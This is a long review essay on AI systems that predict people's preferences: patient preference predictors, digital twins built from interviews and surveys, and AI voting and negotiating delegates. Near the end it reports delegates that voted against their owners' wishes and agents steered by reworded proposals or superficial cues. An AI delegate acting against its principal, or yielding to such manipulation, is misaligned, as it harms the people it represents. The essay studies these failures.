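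In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 a patient's answers to 28 questions and asked it to predict 20 more. Each question offered two cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, side effects and cost. The model was right 53% of the time after seeing five answers and 64% after ten, and more answers made little further difference. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), the same group tested it on choices between donor kidneys. It was right 75.5% of the time after seeing one earlier choice by the patient and 80% after seeing five. One choice reveals little about a person, so much of this accuracy probably came from questions that most patients would answer the same way.

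Both experiments used synthetic patients. For the kidney study, the researchers fitted a formula to real patients' answers and used it to generate 605 artificial patients. The formula assumes that patients make the same kind of random error as the noisily rational diners, so the artificial patients don't panic or misunderstand the question. GPT-4 is also several years old, and newer models may do better.

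In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2025) asked 15 participants in Singapore to train an agent, based on GPT-4o, to act as their proxy. The participants listed the activities and goals that mattered to them, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then made a decision about CPR in each of five scenarios, which ranged from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. They saw the agent's recommendation only after making each decision.

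Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of the 75 cases, or 86.7%. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, which describes a P4 project in Singapore, quotes this figure. But the agent's recommendation matched what participants had just chosen for themselves in only 56 cases. In the other nine cases where they agreed, the agent recommended the opposite of their choice, and they accepted this after reading its reasons. The cases were also a weak test of whether the agent could predict individual preferences, because giving everyone CPR in the first two scenarios, where the outlook was better, and nobody CPR in the last three would have matched 53 of the 75 choices.

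| Test | Who made the choices | Correct predictions | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starke and colleagues | 1,811 Swiss survey participants | Up to 70.6% | Better than partners' guesses |
| Cheng and colleagues, cancer | 50 synthetic patients | 70.5% | 50% by tossing a coin |
| Cheng and colleagues, kidneys | 605 synthetic patients | 75.5% to 80% | 50% by tossing a coin |
| Sim and colleagues | 15 people | 74.7% | 70.7% by the same rule for everyone |

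These results are about as good as or somewhat better than the 68% for relatives, but the percentages are not comparable across rows because some questions are easier than others. Only Starke and colleagues compared their predictor with people who knew the patients, so their result is the best evidence so far that a predictor could improve on a surrogate. Earp and colleagues suggest also testing predictors on people who are close to losing capacity. The predictor would use only older data, and researchers would compare its predictions with what those people say shortly before they lose capacity and, if they recover, afterwards. Even then, someone who has recovered from a serious illness may want something different from what they wanted before it.

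No hospital appears to use such a predictor yet. Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025), in *Patient preference predictors revisited*, report that clinics had adopted none in the 18 years since the idea was first proposed. They attribute this to developers designing predictors as more sophisticated advance directives that give a few general preferences, when doctors in a neurological intensive care unit need help with decisions that change with the patient's condition. Ars Technica reported in October 2025 that no hospital had deployed an "AI surrogate", although one researcher was taking the first steps towards a pilot in the United States. In 2026, Earp and colleagues were still working on their first full prototype.

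Hospitals can also use AI to ask patients about their wishes while they can still answer. Northeastern University (2026) describes a voice assistant that talks to older emergency patients about the end of life. In a pilot study, 49 of 55 patients completed the conversation. The assistant gives patients a chance to decide for themselves, though it can't help those who arrive unconscious.

### Statistics and personal reasons

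In 2018 the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin compared predictors based on population data to statistical evidence in court. Suppose there are 1,000 people in a stadium and only 200 of them bought tickets. The chance that a randomly chosen spectator sneaked in is 80%, but most people think a court should not fine her on that basis. The statistic would be the same even if she had paid. Similarly, if 80% of retired nurses like Ruth would refuse CPR, the predictor would give the same answer even if Ruth were among the 20% who would accept it. Sharadin concludes that if such evidence is unacceptable in court, we should worry about it in hospital too.

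One reply is that a court has a safe option that a hospital lacks. If the court is unsure, it can let the spectator go, because we think it worse to punish an innocent person than to lose the price of a ticket. If Ruth's heart stops, giving her CPR against her wishes and withholding it against her wishes are both serious wrongs. With no other evidence, ignoring the 80% would only make a wrong more likely. If her sister knew something about Ruth herself, the statistic should carry much less weight.

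The P4 is meant to avoid relying on population statistics by learning from Ruth's own words. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues that it can't. If Ruth's emails contain clear statements about resuscitation, her sister would do better to read them. If they don't, the model falls back on patterns from its general training, such as a link between liking horror films and refusing life support. Her sister may not notice that these are population statistics again, because the model presents them in Ruth's voice.

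Marchegiani proposes a search tool that would find relevant statements in a patient's data and show them word for word, with the date and context. The context matters because Ruth may have said "shoot me if I end up like that" as a joke at a party, or in earnest after visiting her mother, and fine-tuning discards the difference. A P4 could cite an email as its reason, but a language model can make up an email or cite one that had no effect on its prediction.

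The argument leaves out evidence that is personal but indirect. Ruth may never have mentioned CPR, but she may have made dozens of decisions that traded comfort against time. Those decisions are evidence of how she would make the next one, even if none of them settles it. Cheng and colleagues' experiments rely on this kind of evidence. A search tool would return the old decisions, but somebody would still have to work out what they implied. A predictor could help with that, provided its output showed the sister when it was based on little evidence.

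Sharadin has also raised two objections to the P4 itself that experiments could test: writing like Ruth is a different task from predicting her medical choices, and rewording a question can change a language model's answer. Earp and colleagues reply that developers can test and combine many wordings, and that wording affects people's answers too.

### Prediction and consent

Another objection would apply even to a perfect predictor. If a program could predict with certainty that Ruth would accept a marriage proposal, she would still not be engaged until she accepted it. On this view, autonomy matters because people run their own lives, and predicting their choices cannot do that for them. The philosopher Marco Annoni has argued that substituted judgement does not get its moral force from respect for autonomy.

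Earp and colleagues defend the more common view that following a patient's former values is a way to respect the autonomy she once had. A guess by Ruth's sister is not an exercise of Ruth's autonomy either, so the objection is no reason to prefer the sister to the program. It is, however, a reason to involve Ruth earlier. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggest that a P4 could draft an advance directive for a person to correct and approve while she still can. Her approval would make the prediction her own decision.

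But a draft can influence the person who checks it. In Sim and colleagues' study, participants accepted the agent's answer in nine of the 19 cases where it contradicted their own. They may have found its reasons convincing or deferred to a fluent explanation. If they had seen the agent's answer before choosing, nobody would have known that they initially disagreed.

People might also give a good predictor too much authority. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that surrogates and doctors might feel bound to follow it, even when they believe something else would be better for the patient. Earp and colleagues would make its use optional and leave people responsible for the decision. Ruth's sister would then be formally free to decide, but she may still find it hard to go against a prediction that seems to express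 Ruth's own wishes. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, propose also using predicted preferences to improve best-interest decisions, where they would be one consideration among several.

### Mistakes in the records

Medical records show what happened to patients, which is often not what they wanted. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the orders in patients' records matched their expressed wishes 30.2% of the time. A program that learned from those orders could predict future orders accurately and still be wrong about most patients' wishes.

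Some wishes also reflect how hospitals have treated people in the past. A do-not-resuscitate order is an instruction to staff not to attempt CPR. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have one, and attributes this to historical mistrust as well as cultural differences. One patient may want CPR because she believes for religious reasons that she should hold on to life, and another because she fears that doctors give up too soon on people like her. Their records would show the same choice, even though the second patient might choose differently in a hospital she trusted.

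Other wishes rest on false beliefs. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023) found in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* that older Swiss adults who overestimated how many people survive CPR were more likely to want it. One of Sim and colleagues' participants said she would accept CPR because "I'm assuming I return to normal", but would refuse it if she would end up on a tube in intensive care until she died.

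Suppose Ruth would want CPR only if it gave her at least a 20% chance of going home. She thinks the chance is 50%, so she ticks "yes" on a survey, but the actual chance for someone in her condition is 5%. A predictor that predicts "yes" will be scored as correct, yet doctors who follow it will give her CPR she would have refused had she known the odds. The program that learned radiologists' errors along with their diagnoses had the same problem.

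Earp and colleagues can reply that the P4 should predict what fits Ruth's values, and that human surrogates pick up her false beliefs too. Correcting a belief about survival is fairly uncontroversial, because doctors can check the survival rate. Researchers could also give people the true odds before asking for their wishes. Mistrust is harder to correct, since a patient who expects poor care may be right, so whoever builds the predictor has to decide which fears the prediction should leave out.

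### Margo

In 1991 a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom he called Margo. She enjoyed reading mysteries, although her place in the book seemed to jump from day to day, and she kept painting much the same picture. Firlik wrote that she was "undeniably one of the happiest people I have known".

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo had signed a document years earlier, when she was fully competent, asking doctors not to treat any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. In his example, she now has pneumonia. Antibiotics would probably cure it, and she would go back to her books and paintings.

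Dworkin thought that the earlier document should prevail. He distinguished experiential interests, which are in having enjoyable experiences, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life as a whole good. Ruth's two hours with the dying patient were unpleasant, but if she is right about them, they served her critical interests. Margo's critical interests may include not ending her life in dementia, however pleasant it is. According to Dworkin, she can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so she cannot have changed her mind about this. He allowed that there might be other good reasons to treat her, but said that doing so would violate her autonomy.

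The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that doctors should treat Margo. Many people take life as it comes and don't care much about its overall shape, so Dworkin's theory may not describe them. People who sign directives may also know little about dementia and imagine it as constant misery. A competent patient can reconsider a refusal when the illness arrives and a doctor explains the options, but Margo no longer can. Dresser also drew on Parfit's work on personal identity. If memory and character make someone the same person over time, and Margo has lost most of hers, it is unclear why the woman who signed the document should have authority over the woman who now has pneumonia.

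The argument about identity is the most vulnerable. Margo's family still visit her as their mother or sister, and nobody thinks that her savings now belong to a stranger. But Dresser's case doesn't depend on that argument. Even if Margo is the same person as before, she is the one who will die, and nothing in her present life gives her a reason to want that.

Suppose that Margo's hospital has two perfect predictors. One, trained on everything she wrote before her illness, predicts that she would refuse the antibiotics. The other, trained on her behaviour since, predicts that she will take them happily. Dworkin would follow the first and Dresser the second. Even if they accepted both predictions, they could still disagree about whether Margo should be kept alive.

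Substituted judgement doesn't resolve the conflict, because it asks what Margo would choose if she had the capacity to decide, and that could describe more than one Margo. She might be the woman who signed the document before experiencing dementia, or someone who regains her capacity for an hour and clearly remembers how contented she has been. This second Margo resembles the fully informed self of the ideal-advisor theories. She has never existed, so there is no record of her decision, and a predictor that simulated her would have to assume how much weight she gives to each part of her life. Earp and colleagues focus on the values a patient held when she last had capacity, but they accept that her present attitudes may deserve consideration in their own right.

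Better evidence could still narrow the dispute. If Margo's letters showed that she refused treatment in advance because she expected to be frightened and miserable, her refusal would rest on a mistake about her future, like a choice about CPR by someone who has the odds wrong. Even a defender of Dworkin could then favour treatment. If the letters showed that she expected to be happy and refused anyway, because she hated the thought of her children remembering her that way, her present happiness would not count against her reasons.

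The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argues that some people with Alzheimer's can still value things, rather than just enjoy them, even when they have lost a sense of their life as a whole. If carers found that Margo was proud of her paintings and upset when she thought she had done one badly, Dworkin's claim that she can't have changed her mind would look much weaker.

Margo could also have written that her refusal should stand even if she later seemed happy. That would remove any doubt about what she wanted when she signed it. Dresser would still want to give her the antibiotics, because Dresser questions how much authority the younger Margo has over the older one, and clearer instructions from the younger Margo cannot settle that.

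## Digital twins built from interviews and surveys

Margo can no longer tell anyone whether a predictor has got her right. A model of a healthy adult is much easier to check, because she can answer the same questions as the model. Researchers use the term "digital twin" for a language model given data about one person so that it can answer as she would. Developers usually build one without any training, by putting the person's data and a new question into the prompt and telling the model to answer as that person. They can also fine-tune a model on people's earlier answers, much as Earp and colleagues would do with a patient's writing for the P4.

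A digital twin can only be as good as the data it is built from. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four language models (GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a 60-question personality test as each person. The models' answers were not consistently more accurate with the posts than without them. The models did best for people with middling scores and often put people with extreme scores too near the middle. Most people are near the middle, so a model can have a low average error without having learned much about anyone. These models are now old, but the same problem recurs with better data and newer models.

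### Interviews with a thousand people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, collected much richer data. They recruited 1,052 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population, and had an AI interview each of them for two hours. The questions came from an existing sociological project and ranged from life stories to views on race and policing. The AI also improvised follow-up questions. For each new question, a program gave GPT-4o a participant's whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and told it to imitate that participant.

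The participants and their twins then completed the same tasks. They answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, took a personality test, and took part in five psychology experiments. They also played five economic games for money, such as the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to share with another. The participants repeated all the tasks two weeks later.

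The best-known result is that the twins were 85% accurate on the General Social Survey. This is a normalised accuracy, which means the twin's agreement with the person divided by the person's agreement with herself two weeks later. The twins gave the same answer as the participants 68.85% of the time, and the participants repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time:

68.85 ÷ 81.25 ≈ 0.85

So if Ruth answered 100 of these questions, her twin would get about 31 of them wrong rather than 15. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), which proposes a way of studying AI copies of personalities, adds that the figure covers only recorded answers to questionnaires. It does not show that Ruth's sister would mistake the twin for Ruth in conversation.

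Dividing by self-agreement is reasonable, because nobody can predict answers that a person gives more or less at random, but self-agreement is not a strict upper limit on accuracy. Suppose Ruth has no firm view on some yes-or-no questions and randomly says yes 70% of the time. She will agree with herself on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of them. A twin that always says yes will agree with her on 70%, which gives it a normalised accuracy of 1.21, though it isn't a better authority on Ruth than she is. Ruth may also have changed some answers because she changed her mind. The twin is scored against her first answers, so it is marked correct when it matches a view she no longer holds.

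The interviews did make the twins more accurate. Twins built only from a person's age, gender, race and political ideology had a normalised accuracy of 0.71, and twins built from a short self-description had 0.70. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy was still 0.79, so a fifth of the interview provided more than half of the gain. In the economic games, however, the interview twins' errors were no smaller than those of the demographic twins.

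### Accuracy and correlation

Companies already sell digital twins for market research, and a start-up based on Park and colleagues' work has raised $100 million. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026), Peng, Gui and colleagues tested twins on a much wider range of questions. They used an existing panel of Americans who had each spent about two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background. They invited these people to join 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. For each participant, GPT-4.1 answered the same new questions with all of that person's earlier answers in its prompt.

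Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as one minus the distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. If Ruth answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin is off by one of six possible steps and scores 0.833. They also measured the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers to the same question, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did too. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 if they are unrelated.

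| Basis for the answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Language model with no personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full twin's accuracy was 0.748, but random guessing would score 0.629. If random guessing is rescaled to 0 and a perfect twin to 1, the full twin scores 0.32 and the model that knew nothing about the person scores 0.28. The full twins were not significantly more accurate than those given only the 14 demographic facts. They did better on correlation, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people.

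A model can score well on accuracy but poorly on correlation, or the reverse. Suppose, for example, that Ruth, Omar and Mei rate how much they would like to work more nights, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). A generic model predicts the same answer for all three, while a personal model predicts a different answer for each.

| | Own answer | Generic model | Personal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 3 | 4 | 5 |
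| Omar | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Mei | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Accuracy | | 89% | 67% |
| Correlation | | 0 | 1 |

The generic model is more accurate because the three nurses' answers are close together, but it doesn't show how they differ. Peng and colleagues count the correlation as zero when a model's answers don't vary. The personal model is always two points too high but puts the nurses in the right order. A ward manager could use it to decide whom to ask first, but an assistant that accepted a shift for anyone with a score above 4 would send Ruth in when she didn't want to go. A proxy model therefore has to capture how Ruth differs from other people and also get her own answer right.

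Park and colleagues had reported a much higher correlation, 0.78, for personality. They calculated it across the traits of one person, whereas Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across people for one question. Most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a model that predicted the same typical profile for everyone could do quite well on the first measure but would score zero on the second.

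The twins' weak results are only partly due to the language model. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional prediction program on the same personal data, plus up to 650 other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. The correlation between its predictions and people's actual answers stayed below 0.29. Apparently, even 500 answers about a person don't contain much information about how she will answer an unrelated question. By this standard the twins did respectably. They had seen no one's answers to the question, yet they matched a conventional program trained on about 180 people's answers to it.

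### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins misrepresented people. The twins differed too little from one another, and their answers varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, their answers were closer to those of the model with no personal data than to those of the people they were imitating. The twins also stereotyped people. Of all the comparisons, a full twin's answers were closest to those of a model that had only the person's demographic facts. If Ruth's opinions are unusual for a nurse of her age, her twin will tend to lose what is unusual about them.

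The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. Compared with the people they modelled, they also tended to report more trust in others, express more acceptance of employers who use algorithms to hire, and rate targeted advertising as less intrusive.

The last distortion is what Peng and colleagues call hyper-rationality. The twins tended to answer factual questions correctly when their humans got them wrong, and they avoided several well-known errors of reasoning, except in famous experiments. In a classic study of defaults, the default option strongly influenced the twins, as it does people, but in a new study it didn't. The model's training data probably included accounts of the classic study. A twin could therefore pass a test based on textbook experiments and still fail to predict whether Ruth would keep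 a default contribution to a new pension plan.

### Newer models and more data

Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but their highest correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. A more recent model has done better in some respects. Park and colleagues built twins of their 1,052 participants with Claude Opus 5.5 in a later version of their paper, retitled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*.

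Given only the interview, the newer model matched participants' answers on 69.4% of the General Social Survey questions, barely more than GPT-4o's 68.85%, though the two analyses are not identical. Adding survey answers to the interview made more difference than using the newer model. In a comparison with 200 participants, twins built from both kinds of data matched their person's answers 73% of the time, while participants matched their own earlier answers 80% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised accuracy of about 0.91.

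These twins also overcame the first two distortions, at least on this survey. They agreed with their person more often (73%) than with a model that had no personal data (64%). Twins that had only demographic facts agreed more often with that model (75%) than with their person (61%). Across eight measures of distortion, the combined data closed about half the gap between demographic twins and real people.

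The results may differ from Peng and colleagues' largely because the questions differed. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews directly answer about one survey question in ten and give some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For instance, someone who mentions that she is a full-time student probably has no workplace supervisor. Peng and colleagues asked about topics as varied as luxury goods and the creativity of other people's ideas, which a person's earlier answers may have barely covered.

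The extra data did not improve predictions in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins with interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for demographic twins and 0.28 for a program that predicted the average choice for everybody. Participants' own choices differed by 0.21 after two weeks. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on participants' answers, the error fell to 0.24, but the model achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer. The games were the part of the test with real stakes. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express without showing how they act on those values when money or reputation is involved. If so, when Ruth says in an interview that she believes in sharing, her twin can predict that she will say so again but may not predict whether she shares.

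Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) show in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that twins can also reproduce an experiment's average result while containing almost no information about individuals. They examined 12 experiments with the same panel as Peng and colleagues, using twins that ran on GPT-4.1-mini. One experiment described a choice to some people in terms of gains and to others in terms of losses. The wording shifted the average answer by 0.76 standard deviations among people and 0.94 among twins, a fairly close match. But among people who saw the same wording, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was only 0.003, and swapping their twins would not have changed the average result.

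Across the experiments, the median correlation of this kind was 0.028, and the highest was 0.26. Wang and colleagues asked whether twins could let researchers survey fewer people. Twins can replace at most a share of human answers equal to the square of the correlation, which is 6.7% for the highest correlation here. Replacing 10% would require a correlation of about 0.32.

They then tried newer models on questions about how Democrats and Republicans see each other, where knowing someone's party should help a lot. The average correlation was 0.22 for GPT-5.4 and 0.19 for both Qwen3.8-27B and its predecessor, although the newer Qwen model matched the average human results better. A company that tests its twins only against averages could therefore release a new model that scores higher but represents individual people no better.

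### Beliefs in new situations

A proxy model will often have to answer questions that the person has never considered. In *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested this separately from the ability to infer what someone already thinks. They interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and housing density, and asked how new conditions would change their opinions. For example, they asked whether people would feel differently about cameras if the footage was kept for only two days and checked only after a problem. Language models then had to predict the answers.

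| Source of the prediction | Current beliefs | Answers in new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everybody | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| Best model | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| The same people two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on new situations, and a system that repeated the most relevant parts of the interview in the prompt did best on current beliefs. The two columns use different scoring, and in the second a prediction counts as correct if it is close enough. The human figures come from only 13 people, but the best model was still about 7 percentage points behind them on current beliefs and 17 points behind in new situations.

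Suppose Ruth and Omar both oppose cameras on the ward. Ruth thinks patients deserve privacy, and Omar thinks the managers would use the footage to discipline staff. A rule that only the police may watch the recordings would satisfy Omar but not Ruth. A twin that has learned only that they both oppose cameras can reproduce their current opinions perfectly but can't predict whose opinion the rule would change. Ng and Russell give a similar reason for inferring a reward function instead of copying a policy.

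Several further tests by Li and colleagues suggest that the models relied on what people had said about the topic and did not learn how they reasoned in general. GPT-4o was right in 39.8% of the new situations when it had only demographic facts, and in 63.1% when it also had the person's interview on the same topic. With somebody else's interview it was right in 39.3%, so the person's own words mattered. But with the person's own interview on a different topic, it was right in only 44.6%.

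Longer interviews hardly affected predictions about new situations. The models mainly had difficulty predicting whether people would change their minds at all. On healthcare, GPT-4o predicted this correctly only 49% of the time, but it predicted the direction of a change correctly 89% of the time. It tended to predict that people would keep their opinions. An assistant with the same tendency would keep refusing an offer on Ruth's behalf after the terms had improved enough for her to accept it.

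The table doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026, so the gap may now be smaller. Park and colleagues' results with Claude Opus 5.5 don't show whether it is, since most of the survey questions are about people's existing attitudes and circumstances.

### Twins that reason better than people

In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) examined hyper-rationality more closely. They built twins from the same panel's data with several models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash, Gemma-4-31B, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen 2.5 Max. Across 17 decision tasks, the twins' accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72%, but their correlations with individual people's answers were mostly below 0.30.

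Many of the errors came from the twins reasoning better than the people they modelled. One task tested anchoring by mentioning a high or a low number and then asking how many African countries there are. The twins that ran on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases, whichever number was mentioned. In another task, the best strategy was always to bet on the more likely outcome. If a light is red 70% of the time, always guessing red is right 70% of the time, while guessing red on 70% of occasions is right only 58% of the time. The models all picked the best strategy, but only 30% of people did.

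DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of the 16 human biases that Zhang and Ma tested, while the other models reproduced between five and seven. The models' tendency to show fewer biases than people may come partly from the training that turns a model that predicts text into a helpful assistant. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites evidence that this later stage of training makes models of several families behave less like people. This is plausible because users want an assistant to give them the right number of countries rather than the number they would have guessed themselves.

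These answers are all errors if the twin is meant to predict Ruth, but she might welcome some of them as advice. Peng and colleagues suggest that twins may be more promising as "well-informed advisors" than as copies. A twin that bets on red every time does what Ruth would presumably do if she thought the problem through. That is close to what Ludwig and colleagues mean by considered judgement, and by that standard the twin is right where Ruth's own first answer was wrong.

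Other differences are harder to classify. In one of Zhang and Ma's tasks, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine, but at most 9.4% of the twins refused it with any model for which they report a figure. Psychologists attribute such refusals to omission bias, a tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal or greater harm from doing nothing. Suppose a disease kills 10 in 10,000 children, and a vaccine that prevents it kills 5 in 10,000. A parent who refuses the vaccine doubles the risk to her child. Most people would call this a mistake, and many parents would change their minds once they saw the numbers. But a parent who believes that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one could understand the numbers and still refuse.

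In the economic games, Park and colleagues measured hyper-rationality by how far the twins' choices leaned towards whatever earned the player the most money. In the dictator game, this means keeping everything. If Ruth would give away half and her twin's advice is to keep it all, that advice replaces her values with those of the single-minded egoist in Sen's *Rational Fools*, rather than correcting a mistake in her reasoning. The twins' answers also showed less concern about targeted advertising than their humans' answers did, but that doesn't make them more rational, since people can reasonably disagree about privacy.

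In all these cases, the data show only that the twin's answer differs from the person's. Researchers could find out which differences are improvements by giving people the relevant facts and arguments, asking them again, and seeing whether they move towards the twin's answer. This would work well for the question about the number of countries. For the questions about vaccines and sharing money, the result would also depend on who chose the arguments.

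### The word "twin"

In *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026) object to calling these models twins. Engineers use the term for a computer model of a physical object, such as a turbine, that sensors continuously update. By this definition, a car's dashboard display is a digital twin, but a detailed 3D model that never changes is not. Nobody mistakes the model of a turbine for the turbine, and engineers can measure how closely the model matches it.

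Most of the twins in these studies would fail this definition because nothing updates them. An interview records what Ruth said on one afternoon in March. If her daughter leaves home in June and she starts to enjoy night shifts again, her twin will still answer as she would have in March. More frequent interviews or access to her messages could keep it up to date. But a turbine's sensors measure the temperature and pressure that engineers want to know, whereas Ruth's messages are only evidence of what she wants. She may write them when she is tired or trying to be polite.

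Annoni and colleagues also reason that because identical twins are separate individuals who are very much alike, a digital twin should at least be very similar to the person. They distinguish three kinds of similarity: behaviourist (the model's answers resemble the person's), representational (it represents her mind in the right way) and phenomenal (it has experiences like hers). They argue that current systems don't qualify as twins in any of these senses.

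The behaviourist reading is the least demanding. For this reading, Annoni and colleagues require only that Ruth and people who know her would recognise the twin's answers as the kind of thing she says and would endorse. The twin needn't give the exact answer she would have given on a particular occasion, because her own answers depend on her mood and on whom she has just been talking to. This is a fair test of whether the word "twin" fits, but it would be a poor test of a proxy model, because a twin could discuss night shifts in Ruth's style, with her jokes and usual complaints, and still accept shifts she would have refused. People may also endorse an answer because it is persuasive, as some of Sim and colleagues' participants may have done.

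Annoni and colleagues see misplaced trust as the main danger. They are especially concerned about grieving families who talk to a simulation of someone who has died, and about patients whose doctors might rely on a predictor. The word "twin" may do little harm in research papers, since Peng and colleagues use it throughout and still report their results bluntly. It matters more to a relative who has never seen those results and hears that the hospital has consulted the patient's "twin". Peng and colleagues think "comparative profiles" would be more accurate, because their twins were somewhat better at showing how people differ than at predicting any one person's answer. But with an average correlation of 0.2, even the comparisons would often be wrong.

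## AI delegates that vote and negotiate

If an AI delegate gets one of Ruth's opinions wrong while casting her vote or selling her bicycle, she has to live with the outcome, whereas the same mistake by a twin in a market survey gives a company one more bad answer among thousands. A delegate also deals with people and programs trying to get something from it, and they can change their tactics once they learn how it responds.

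### A class of AI legislators

In 2026 the political scientist Andrew Hall taught a class at Stanford in which thirty undergraduates built AI delegates and sent them into a mock legislature (Hall, Fleming and Mayhew, *Training AI to Govern for Us*, 2026). The students first voted on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that their votes would later be used as a test. Each student then talked to Claude about how they would vote and why. A program saved the answers in a file and added the file to the prompt of the student's delegate, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

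On average, the delegates matched 62% of their owners' ten votes, and two matched all ten. One of those two owners noticed after about twenty questions that Claude kept returning to subjects she had covered, so she asked for ten questions she would find really hard. The other answered only a few questions but told Claude to argue with him. Hall and colleagues think that pressing people like this is promising, and calculate that coin tosses would produce two perfect scores about 1 time in 4,600. But most of the delegates were probably a little more accurate than a coin toss. If thirty delegates each had a 62% chance of matching their owner's vote on each proposal, two or more would get perfect scores about 1 time in 40, so the scores are weak evidence for either method.

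In the legislature, each delegate had 100 tokens and voted on the three proposals that had divided the class most. Delegates could make speeches and pay each other for votes, and the software enforced every deal they accepted. The students could read their delegates' reasoning but could not overrule them. One delegate sold its vote on the proposal its owner cared least about, then spent the tokens on the other two. Its owner thought this was just what he would have wanted. Another delegate voted against its owner's wishes every time and gave no clear reason. A third switched sides on the one proposal its owner cared most about. Many delegates paid others that were already voting their way.

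For this kind of bargaining, a delegate needs an estimate of how much each issue matters to the person, as well as an accurate prediction of their votes. Suppose Ruth's staff council is voting on longer café hours and on a limit to consecutive night shifts, and she favours both. Another delegate offers to support the limit if hers votes against the longer café hours. If the limit is worth 5 to her and the longer hours 1, and both votes are decisive, she gains 4 from the deal. If she eats at the café every night and rarely works two nights running, the values might be reversed, and she would lose 4. Her yes-or-no votes would be the same in both cases. She may never have asked herself how many extra café hours the limit is worth, so even a long interview might not contain the answer.

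Hall and colleagues concluded that a delegate must know what its owner would fight for, what she would trade away and what she would never give up, and that almost none of their delegates had learned this. They note that the tokens had no value outside the game, and that they don't yet know which of its rules mattered most.

### Shareholder votes

Hall has also built a delegate for his own votes as a shareholder. Fund managers often follow the advice of two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, on how to vote at companies' annual meetings, and the bank JPMorgan is reportedly replacing such advisers with an AI system for $7 trillion of its clients' assets. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, Hall describes setting out his political philosophy with Claude's help, then asking the delegate about a proposal that Microsoft report on human-rights risks in its AI systems. It recommended voting no, for reasons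 he recognised as his own. It then took him about ten minutes to get the delegate to recommend voting yes, by changing the text of the proposal without changing what Microsoft would have to do.

He also wrote instructions for an AI adviser that imitated ISS. On 35 real proposals, it agreed with ISS more than 90% of the time, but small changes to the instructions noticeably altered the rate. Whoever writes the instructions for such a system therefore has some control over how it votes.

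The author of a proposal wants Ruth's delegate to vote yes, whereas a survey researcher usually doesn't mind how her twin answers. If many shareholders use delegates, authors will test their wording on the same models, so a delegate's record on older proposals will be a poor guide to how it handles new ones. Sellers have the same incentive to influence shopping agents, and *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that superficial cues easily changed what those agents chose.

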